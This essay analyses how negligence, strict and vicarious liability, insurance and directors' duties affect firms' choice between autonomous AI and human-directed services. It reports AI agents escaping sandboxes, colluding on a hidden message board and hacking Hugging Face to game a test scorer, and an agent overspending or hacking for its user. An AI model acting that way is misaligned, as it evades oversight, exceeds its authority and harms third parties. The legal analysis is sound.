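# Whether liability, insurance and directors' duties make autonomous AI operation costlier than human-directed services

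## How liability could change the choice between autonomous and human-directed firms

Some businesses give employees artificial intelligence (AI) tools for particular tasks but leave decisions to the employees. Others let AI systems run a whole activity, such as answering customers or ordering supplies, without anyone approving each step. Either arrangement can injure people outside the business, and the law may then require the business to compensate them. Companies commonly insure against such claims. Directors, who oversee a company on its shareholders' behalf, also have legal duties that affect how much they may leave to machines.

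These costs matter to a dispute in AI governance about whether competition will gradually push people out of running firms. If firms run by AI are cheaper and faster, they should take customers from firms that keep people in charge. But they would lose some, perhaps all, of that advantage if they also do more harm and have to pay for it.

"Autonomous operation" means running a business activity through AI that decides and acts without a person approving each consequential step. In a "human-directed service", AI does bounded tasks while people set the goals and approve the consequential actions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies them on a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that helps to separate the two. Operation is autonomous if the AI's actions take effect with nobody able to stop them, or if a person only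 watches and could interrupt. A service is human-directed if a person approves each case or uses the system as a tool. Under the study's coding rules, an automatic threshold applied to every output is not human review, though a firm could easily describe it as oversight.

### The argument that competition favours autonomous firms

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an influential scenario in which software reads a company's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones close deals faster, trade increasingly with each other, and become a "production web" that needs no input from anyone outside it. By the time people agree that the web is working against them, they depend on it too heavily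 to stop it.

A national liability rule would face competitive pressure from countries with looser rules. In one version of Critch's story, banks automate to avoid being left behind, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. In another, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Competitive pressure to produce leads every version to the same ending, even if nobody wants it.

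The story mentions liability in only one sentence. Critch writes that goods have become so cheap and plentiful that it is difficult or impossible to make a case for liability or harm against the companies, because the legal system relies on the consumer welfare standard. That standard belongs to competition law, where courts use it to test whether buyers end up worse off. It doesn't apply to claims under tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs claim money. A person whose bank account an AI system has emptied can sue under tort law however cheap the company's goods are. The story therefore leaves open whether ordinary damages claims would have slowed these companies much earlier, while they were still competing with firms run by people.

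Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. AI systems can also be copied for the price of computing power, while human expertise takes years to train. Existing law already gives AI a further advantage, because employers of people must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions that have few equivalents for AI.

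This argument is based on incentives and includes no cost figures for any industry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for all assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has force against predictions about civilisation as a whole, but the question of liability arises on the much weaker assumption that, in some line of business, AI acting alone costs less than AI plus a person who approves what it does.

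### Bounded services under human direction

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which predates Critch's story, offers an alternative. It argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. Some of these services could develop new ones, and people would choose among the results.

One objection is that competition will force people to give AI control. Drexler answered it by separating tactical from strategic decisions. Drexler conceded that AI will take control in missile guidance and high-speed financial trading, where waiting for a person means losing. In long-term planning, quality matters more than speed and there is time to deliberate. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", as Drexler put it, and a person can choose among them without falling behind.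 Drexler also expected senior people to keep their authority because, without high confidence that AI systems will choose as people would wish, delegating increasingly high-level decisions brings more risk and less benefit.

That argument is fairly persuasive for the top of a company, but it applies less to the middle, where a firm grants refunds, changes prices, pays invoices and picks suppliers thousands of times a day. A person would have time to check any of these decisions, though few are important enough to deserve much deliberation. Whether a firm keeps a person in that role depends largely on what the checking costs and what it prevents. Drexler also argues that effective oversight is a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything for them. Where customers will pay for such oversight, human direction has an advantage even without liability.

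### The legal and insurance terms

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an incident in Australia in which a user asked an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Suppose a business had deployed the agent and the other customer had suffered a real loss.

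Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes a general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The bumped customer would have to show that the business had been careless, for instance in testing the agent or giving it access to other people's systems.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone took reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however well he built the fence. Likewise, under strict liability a careful firm must pay for the accidents that its care does not prevent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who regard AI as useful to society will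 probably not hold its makers strictly liable. If Calo is right, most claims against AI makers will depend on whether the maker was negligent.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for harm an employee caused. Wicke (2012), in *Vicarious Liability*, gives the usual European justification that the employer gains from acting through other people and should bear the added risk to third parties in exchange. In the United States, an employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment, which courts judge partly by the kind of work the employee was hired to do and the employee's motive (Geistfeld, 2024).

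A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Company directors owe one to the company and its shareholders, and it may require them to monitor automated processes. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that a large corporation might need, at a minimum, a programme to check its compliance with the law. It adds that directors could probably satisfy their duty without adding human checks if an autonomous tool is truly independent and outperforms human tax specialists. On that reading, directors must ensure that competent people or AI systems do the checking, and the cost of this duty to autonomous firms would fall as AI improves.

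The premium is the price of an insurance policy. A Wisconsin rule for another line of insurance divides it into a part based on the expected cost of claims and a "loading" for expenses, profit or contingencies. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Insurers often set it as a total for the whole policy period. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, calls this total the aggregate.

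### How damages become a cost of doing business

A firm cannot know which job will end in a lawsuit, but it can estimate the average harm per job. If one job in a thousand causes $70,000 of harm to somebody else, the expected harm is $70 per job. Whether any of that $70 affects the firm depends on how the firm pays it.

Firms normally pay much of the cost of liability as insurance premiums. The insurer collects from many firms and pays the few that face claims, so each firm replaces a rare large loss with regular smaller payments. Firms can pass premiums on to customers through higher prices, as Wicke notes about employers. Premiums still affect competition, because a firm with a lower premium can charge less.

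Settlements are agreed payments that end a claim, usually before a court rules on it. The insurer pays covered settlements up to the policy limit, and the firm pays the rest. A prudent firm sets aside reserves for these payments, which are also a cost because it cannot spend that money on growth. The sums can be large for leading AI firms. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

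An AI company can owe a large sum for reasons unrelated to how autonomously its models operate. Anthropic's settlement, for example, was with authors whose books it had copied. A company that trained its models the same way would owe the same money whether its customers ran them autonomously or under close human direction. *Whose Risks Count?* classes a developer's copying of works for training as human support, the least autonomous level on its scale.

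Insurers can influence firms' behaviour through means other than price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several, including deductibles that leave part of each loss with the policyholder, monitoring, and refusal to cover firms that ignore certain safety practices. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but the article also acknowledges the opposing effect of moral hazard, in which policyholders have less reason to be careful once an insurer is paying. This effect grows with the amount of cover. CSIS adds that operating uninsured is rarely viable for a modern business, partly because customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they have cover. An insurer that made human approval a condition of its policy could therefore keep a firm from operating autonomously, regardless of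 which option was cheaper.

### The break-even condition

Where no such condition applies, the choice comes down to adding up costs. Let C be the operating cost of one job and H the expected harm to others from that job, with A marking autonomous operation and H, as a subscript, human direction. Let s be the share of harm paid, the fraction of expected harm that the firm ends up paying for, directly or through premiums. An autonomous job then costs the firm C_A + s × H_A, and a human-directed job costs it C_H + s × H_H. Human direction is cheaper only if

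s × (H_A − H_H) > C_H − C_A

The left side of the condition is the extra liability from autonomy, and the right side is the savings in wages, delay and supervision. The condition assumes that customers pay the same for either version, that firms pay the same share of harm under both, and that insurers add nothing for expenses or profit. Each assumption is false to some degree, and Drexler's point about the value of oversight is a reason to doubt that customers would pay the same.

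*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar sum, adding the direct cost of automation, the cost of oversight and the expected harm. The expected harm depends on the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. Human approval mainly reduces the second factor, by catching failures before they reach anyone. In this model, the cheapest level of automation falls when failures become more likely or more severe, or when oversight becomes cheaper. However, the formula counts all of the harm as the organisation's own cost, an assumption that s relaxes.

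In an invented example, a job costs $60 with autonomous AI and $100 with a person directing it. The expected harm to others is $70 for the autonomous version and $15 for the human-directed version.

| Invented example, per job | Autonomous operation | Human-directed service |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $60 | $100 |
| Expected harm to others | $70 | $15 |
| Cost to a firm that pays for all the harm | $130 | $115 |
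| Cost to a firm that pays for 40% of the harm | $88 | $106 |

If the firm pays for all the harm it causes, human direction costs it $15 less per job. If it pays for only 40 percent, autonomous operation costs it $18 less, even though the total cost to everyone is still $130 for autonomous operation and $115 for human direction. People outside the firm bear the remaining $42 of harm from each autonomous job. The two options cost the firm the same when it pays for about 73 percent of the harm, which is the $40 saved by operating autonomously divided by the $55 of extra harm. Below that share, a firm that keeps its people is at a cost disadvantage, and its directors could defend replacing them as cost control.

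Firms can also mix the two arrangements by having people review only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models that choice. It assumes that the harm from an unreviewed action grows as more actions go unreviewed, because uncaught errors lead to more errors. If c is the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one before compounding, and β the strength of that compounding, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h) / (2βh), whenever that falls between zero and one. For an agent whose h is 80 percent of c, the paper puts the share at 8 percent, so people review nearly everything.

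They also assume that the firm pays for all the harm. If the firm paid for only 40 percent of it, h would fall to 40 percent of its value, and the same formula would give an unreviewed share of about two-thirds. The model is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data, so the particular figures mean little. But it suggests that paying for only part of the harm can lead a firm to drop much of its human review well before it decides to go fully autonomous.

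### When the price signal fails

Liability acts as a price signal when a firm must bear the cost itself and changes its choices as a result. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that this signal will be strong, and that people who are fully liable for an AI agent's actions will control it tightly. De Chiara, Manna and Singh are more cautious in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In their theoretical model, making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. Under the break-even condition, there are three ways a firm could face liability and still choose autonomy.

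**The harm is not paid for.** A victim may be unable to prove negligence, or a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay what a court awards. Some harm has no claimant. The loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, for example, is spread over everyone and causes no individual injury that a court would recognise, so it is not included in H. Liability could slow the change they describe only indirectly, by making companies pay for the ordinary accidents that occur during it.

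Liability payments can also fail to change the choice when the wrong firm makes them. Suppose an insurer cannot tell autonomous customers from human-directed ones and charges both $42.50 per job, the average of the two expected harms in the example. The insurer collects enough to pay every claim, but autonomy now costs $102.50 against $142.50 for human-directed work, the same $40 advantage it would have with no liability. Such a premium charges for any use of AI but adds nothing extra for autonomy. This is a real risk, because CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist.

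**Autonomy is not the more harmful option.** Suppose the autonomous version in the example does $10 of expected harm instead of $70. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes now spends $70 on an autonomous job and $115 on a human-directed one. Autonomy's cost advantage is $45, up from $40 without liability, and stricter enforcement would only help the autonomous firm. This is good news for accident victims but less welcome for anyone counting on liability to keep people in charge, because a firm facing large damages can make its autonomous system safer instead of bringing people back. Either response reduces the damages it owes, and the firm will take the cheaper one.

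**The saving is too large.** With the original harms, if the operating cost of the autonomous version falls to $40, autonomy saves $60 and adds $55 in harm. The autonomous version is then cheaper, at $110 against $115, even if the firm pays for all the harm. Only a charge greater than the harm could make the human-directed version cheaper. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find a case for such a charge in a model of semi-autonomous products like self-driving vehicles. Raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it discourages research. Their result does not carry over easily to the $110 job, where autonomy is also cheaper for society, at least on the harms counted. Courts would need a reason beyond those harms to charge more, and tort law does not now recognise the diffuse loss of influence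 as one.

The saving from autonomous operation is also the number most likely to change. As AI gets cheaper and better, C_A falls while an hour of human approval costs about as much as before, so the saving grows. In the original example, a firm had to pay for 73 percent of the harm before human direction became cheaper. With the autonomous cost at $50, it would have to pay for 91 percent. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the harder companies will work to get around it. If they are right, a larger saving would also give firms more reason to avoid paying for the harm.

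## Air Canada's chatbot and an employer's liability for AI

A firm could try to avoid paying for harm by arguing that its software, not the firm, was responsible. Air Canada came close to this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars that it lost at the Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page of the same website, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought flights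 in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. Taken literally, this would also excuse the airline for information from its human staff. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for this argument, which is Rivers's reading of a defence that the airline barely developed.

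Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Moffatt easily established most of these. On carelessness, Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

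The decision does not describe how Air Canada built, tested or monitored the chatbot. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not have involved a modern language model. Rivers appears to have inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the lack of a good explanation for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) reads the ruling as an incremental step from earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools.

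The ruling also carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears small claims up to C$5,000, according to the Government of British Columbia's page on the *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act*. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000* says a judge may remove a claim from the tribunal if the issue is important enough for a court "to establish a precedent", which implies that the tribunal's own rulings set none. The law academic Steve Hedley, in a message to other lawyers headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. A higher court hearing a well-prepared defence would probably examine much more closely whether the company had been careless.

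### Why employers pay for their employees' mistakes

If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the claim could have relied on vicarious liability.

1. The employee commits a wrong, such as taking less care than a reasonable person would in that job.
2. The employee does so within the scope of the job. Misquoting a fare to a customer falls within it, while hitting a cyclist on a weekend trip in a borrowed company van usually does not.
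3. The employer must pay, even if it did nothing wrong itself. It may have hired carefully, trained the employee well and checked the work, but none of that is a defence.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes this rule as a special case of the principle that people answer for what their agents do on their behalf. An employer may also be liable for its own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) names two common grounds, negligent hiring and negligent supervision. These are harder for a claimant to prove than vicarious liability because they require evidence about how the firm chose or managed the employee, not just evidence of the employee's mistake.

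The first step fails with software because only a legal person can commit negligence, and an AI system is not one. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has the same limit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes its standard definition of agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot legally be agents in this sense. If no employee has done wrong, the employer has no one else's wrong to answer for, so the claimant has to prove that the firm itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system.

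Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about US law, under which deployers are liable only for negligence. They owe a general duty of care for risks of physical harm, but for other harms, whether a duty exists depends on their relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient. Negligence law also sometimes limits claims for purely financial losses. These limits don't favour AI, because they also apply to human employees' mistakes.

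### The same mistake made by a person and by an AI

Suppose a storm damages a bakery's roof. The owner asks her insurer whether her policy covers a $20,000 emergency repair by her own roofer. A claims handler opens the wrong version of the policy and tells her it does. She pays the roofer, and the insurer then refuses to reimburse her because the correct version excludes the repair.

To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, she must show that a reasonable handler would have opened the right version, that answering her was part of the handler's job, and that she reasonably relied on the answer. If she shows all three, the insurer owes her $20,000, even though the handler had excellent training and the insurer checks a tenth of all answers.

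An AI system might instead answer her question and make the same mistake. No employee would have seen the question, so she would have to find carelessness elsewhere in the firm. For example, the insurer may never have tested the system on old policies, or may have ignored complaints about it. But if the insurer can show that it tested the system thoroughly, found it as accurate as its staff and audited it every week, a court may decide that it took reasonable care, and the owner would bear the $20,000 loss.

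If the handlers and the AI each make this mistake once in 1,000 answers, the expected harm is $20 per answer for both. Assume that every mistake by a handler is careless and leads to a successful claim. The insurer then pays an average of $20 in damages per handler answer. If customers can prove the firm's own carelessness in only half of the AI cases, it pays $10 per AI answer. The $10 difference is a subsidy for automation, since the AI is no safer. Even if the AI made twice as many mistakes as the handlers, the insurer would pay no more in damages for it.

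This changes the break-even condition, which assumed that a firm pays the same share of harm under both arrangements. It could also discourage firms from keeping a person in charge of an AI system. If a handler has to approve each of the AI's answers and carelessly approves a wrong one, the customer can again base a claim on an employee's negligence, for which the insurer is vicariously liable. The insurer can eliminate that basis for a claim by removing the handler.

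A firm that removes the handler might still be negligent for doing so. Under the Learned Hand formula, which US courts use to test for negligence, a firm need not take precautions that cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. If checking each answer costs $25 and prevents at most $20 of harm, leaving out the check is reasonable, and a firm that is careful in other ways owes nothing for the remaining mistakes. In the earlier invented example, however, human direction cost $40 more per job and prevented $55 of harm. A victim who could prove those figures would have a good argument that operating autonomously was careless. Negligence law can therefore make autonomous operation costlier, but only where human approval is worth its cost, and the firm holds most of the figures a victim would need to prove that.

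### How much the gap is worth to firms

The subsidy is probably smaller than the bakery example suggests, because contract law has no comparable gap. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which software can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew what the software was doing. A firm that breaks such a contract can owe damages even if it was not careless. The gap therefore matters most for people who have no contract with the firm, and for statements, like the chatbot's, that customers rely on but that may not be part of their contract.

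Firms may also find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen what their AI would do because, as Herbosch points out, a claimant only has to show that the general category of harm was foreseeable. An insurer that lets an AI answer questions about cover should expect some wrong answers, even if it couldn't have predicted a particular one. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, similarly argues that excusing developers because the exact path to an injury was novel or obscure would misallocate responsibility.

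AI also creates new risks for its deployer. A handler's lapse usually affects one customer, whereas a fault in an AI system may affect thousands. If the firm knew about the fault and left the system running, all of them could use the same internal emails as evidence. Herbosch adds that firms that fail to monitor their systems may struggle to show they were diligent. If other courts infer carelessness from a wrong answer as readily as Rivers did, little of the gap will remain.

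Still, replacing staff with AI does seem to remove some liability for a firm that tests and monitors the AI well. The firm no longer owes damages for individual lapses that reasonable supervision would not have caught. None of these works estimates how much that saves. Ayres and Balkin think the law should not allow this saving, and that people should not generally be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

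### Proposals for closing the gap

The simplest solution is to treat whatever the AI does as the firm's own act, which is roughly how Rivers treated the words on Air Canada's website. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a general version that separates whether an AI is a legal person from whose conduct its behaviour counts as. A court could then attribute the behaviour to a company without giving the AI any rights or duties.

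One difficulty is deciding which company should be liable. The law firm Jones Walker, summarising the proposal, lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as candidates, and each would have reason to blame the others. Another difficulty is that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. If everything the agent did had counted as Heyneman's own act, he might have owed the full amount.

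Even if a court decides that the insurer itself opened the wrong policy, it must also decide whether the insurer was negligent. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the act by the objective standards that already apply to people. On the most demanding reading of their proposal, the court would ask whether a reasonable claims handler would have made the AI's mistake. The bakery owner would then win without having to prove anything about the insurer's testing.

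Ayres and Balkin do not apply that reading consistently. They write that holding AI to an objective standard means holding the people and organisations that use it to reasonable care. When discussing defamation, they compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, which makes its designers liable if they were negligent in designing or training it. A claimant would then again have to prove that a company was careless, and much of the gap would remain.

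The more demanding version also has problems, because AI systems and people make different mistakes. Herbosch gives the example of an image-recognition system that fails after a change of a few pixels that no person would notice. Judged as a person, the system would look negligent even if it made far fewer mistakes than people overall, so a firm could adopt the safer option and still lose in court when it failed. But employers already pay for careless mistakes by good employees, and a firm whose AI makes half as many mistakes would still pay for fewer of them, which weakens this objection. It seems more worrying that a human standard could be too lenient on mistakes that people often make but software could easily avoid. Herbosch suggests that as AI improves, matching human performance may no longer be enough.

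A third reform would extend employers' liability to AI systems by treating them as employees. Kolt mentions that conflicting views on this could be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the AI's autonomy. Such a rule would come closer than the other two reforms to making firms pay for autonomy itself. Those reforms make firms pay for harm, and would at most make a firm liable for its AI's mistakes as it is for its employees'.

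Herbosch considers vicarious liability for AI misplaced because current law treats these systems as tools. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. Kolt also worries that employers' usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl fear that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does.

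The scope-of-employment rule would also need rethinking. Employers are usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao compares this with an AI agent that drifts from its task without checking with its user. Applying the employee rule unchanged would release the deployer from liability when its agent behaved most unpredictably, even though an AI has no private purposes. Yao proposes combining the rule with product liability for the developer.

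In agency law, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts. Lee (2025) argues, as an objection in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, that developers are "shadow principals" of the agents they sell, because they keep persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence over what the agents do for their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that an agent may reflect the interests of platforms or advertisers. An employer rarely shares control of its staff with an outside company in this way.

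If the deployer alone had to pay as the employer, the developer might have too little reason to fix a fault that only it could fix. A large deployer could demand that the developer cover such losses, but a small business would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. Lee still proposes keeping agency law, but adapting it to account for developers' control.

### What California's AB 316 changes

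California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This rules out the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

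Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how much of the blame belongs to someone else), according to Counsel Stack's copy of *California § 1714.46*. People also remain liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, a rule that the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* lists as existing law. A claimant suing for negligence must therefore still show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused a loss.

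In California, then, the bakery owner's insurer could not defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own. It could still argue that it had tested and supervised the system properly, and if the court agreed, her negligence claim would fail. AB 316 doesn't make firms vicariously liable for their software. It also doesn't make autonomous operation more expensive than other uses of AI, since it adds no charge. Yao notes that the law also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

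### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

A lawsuit in the federal court for Northern California is testing whether the seller of an AI system can be liable as its customers' agent. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

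Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. The law firm Seyfarth reported that in July 2024 the court rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but let him proceed with the claim that it was an agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court reasoned that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Because the alleged agent is a company, the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The ruling gives victims a way to sue the developer, whose control worries Lee.

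The claim depends on how much the employers delegated. Workday looks like an agent doing the employer's job if its software rejects people by itself, and more like an ordinary supplier if the software only sorts applications and recruiters make the decisions. The theory could make autonomous operation riskier for vendors and give them a reason to design products that leave decisions to their customers' staff. That would not necessarily help the customers, who remain subject to discrimination law themselves.

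Workday's defence relies on this distinction. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company says it only supplies the software and that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features as from nearly 500 that had not.

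No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports that the proposed classes could include millions of applicants, and that the hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

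## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident under negligence and strict liability

Moffatt and Mobley complained about software they had dealt with as a customer and a job applicant, respectively. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a third party with no part in the test. Under a negligence rule, OpenAI would owe it damages only for carelessness. Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe damages regardless of how careful it had been, so even a careful firm has a reason to ask whether it should run agents without human approval at all.

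### The break-in and its cost

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. It kept the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from each other and the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got past the sandboxes from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, and no person approved any of these steps.

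Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published before it knew who was responsible. The company found no tampering with its public models and did not state the cost of the clean-up. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

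Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. That figure is not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss.

The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the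 scorer worked, although Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

The agents were pursuing a good score on OpenAI's test, much as an overzealous salesman breaks the law to meet a target, so it would be hard to describe the attack as a "frolic". But the investigators did not judge whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier episodes during training were outside their remit.

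### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

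Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He does not ask for damages for Hugging Face.

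The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived, which would bring the total to $5 billion if a million users were deceived. Neither sum is based on Hugging Face's losses from the break-in. An order to have people watch the tests might affect OpenAI's choices more than the penalty, since it would directly raise the cost of running agents unattended.

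OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

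Others are pursuing OpenAI without claiming compensation. A coalition of 15 states has demanded more transparency about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Four advocacy groups want an injunction against OpenAI and four other developers, as set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

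### What reasonable care required

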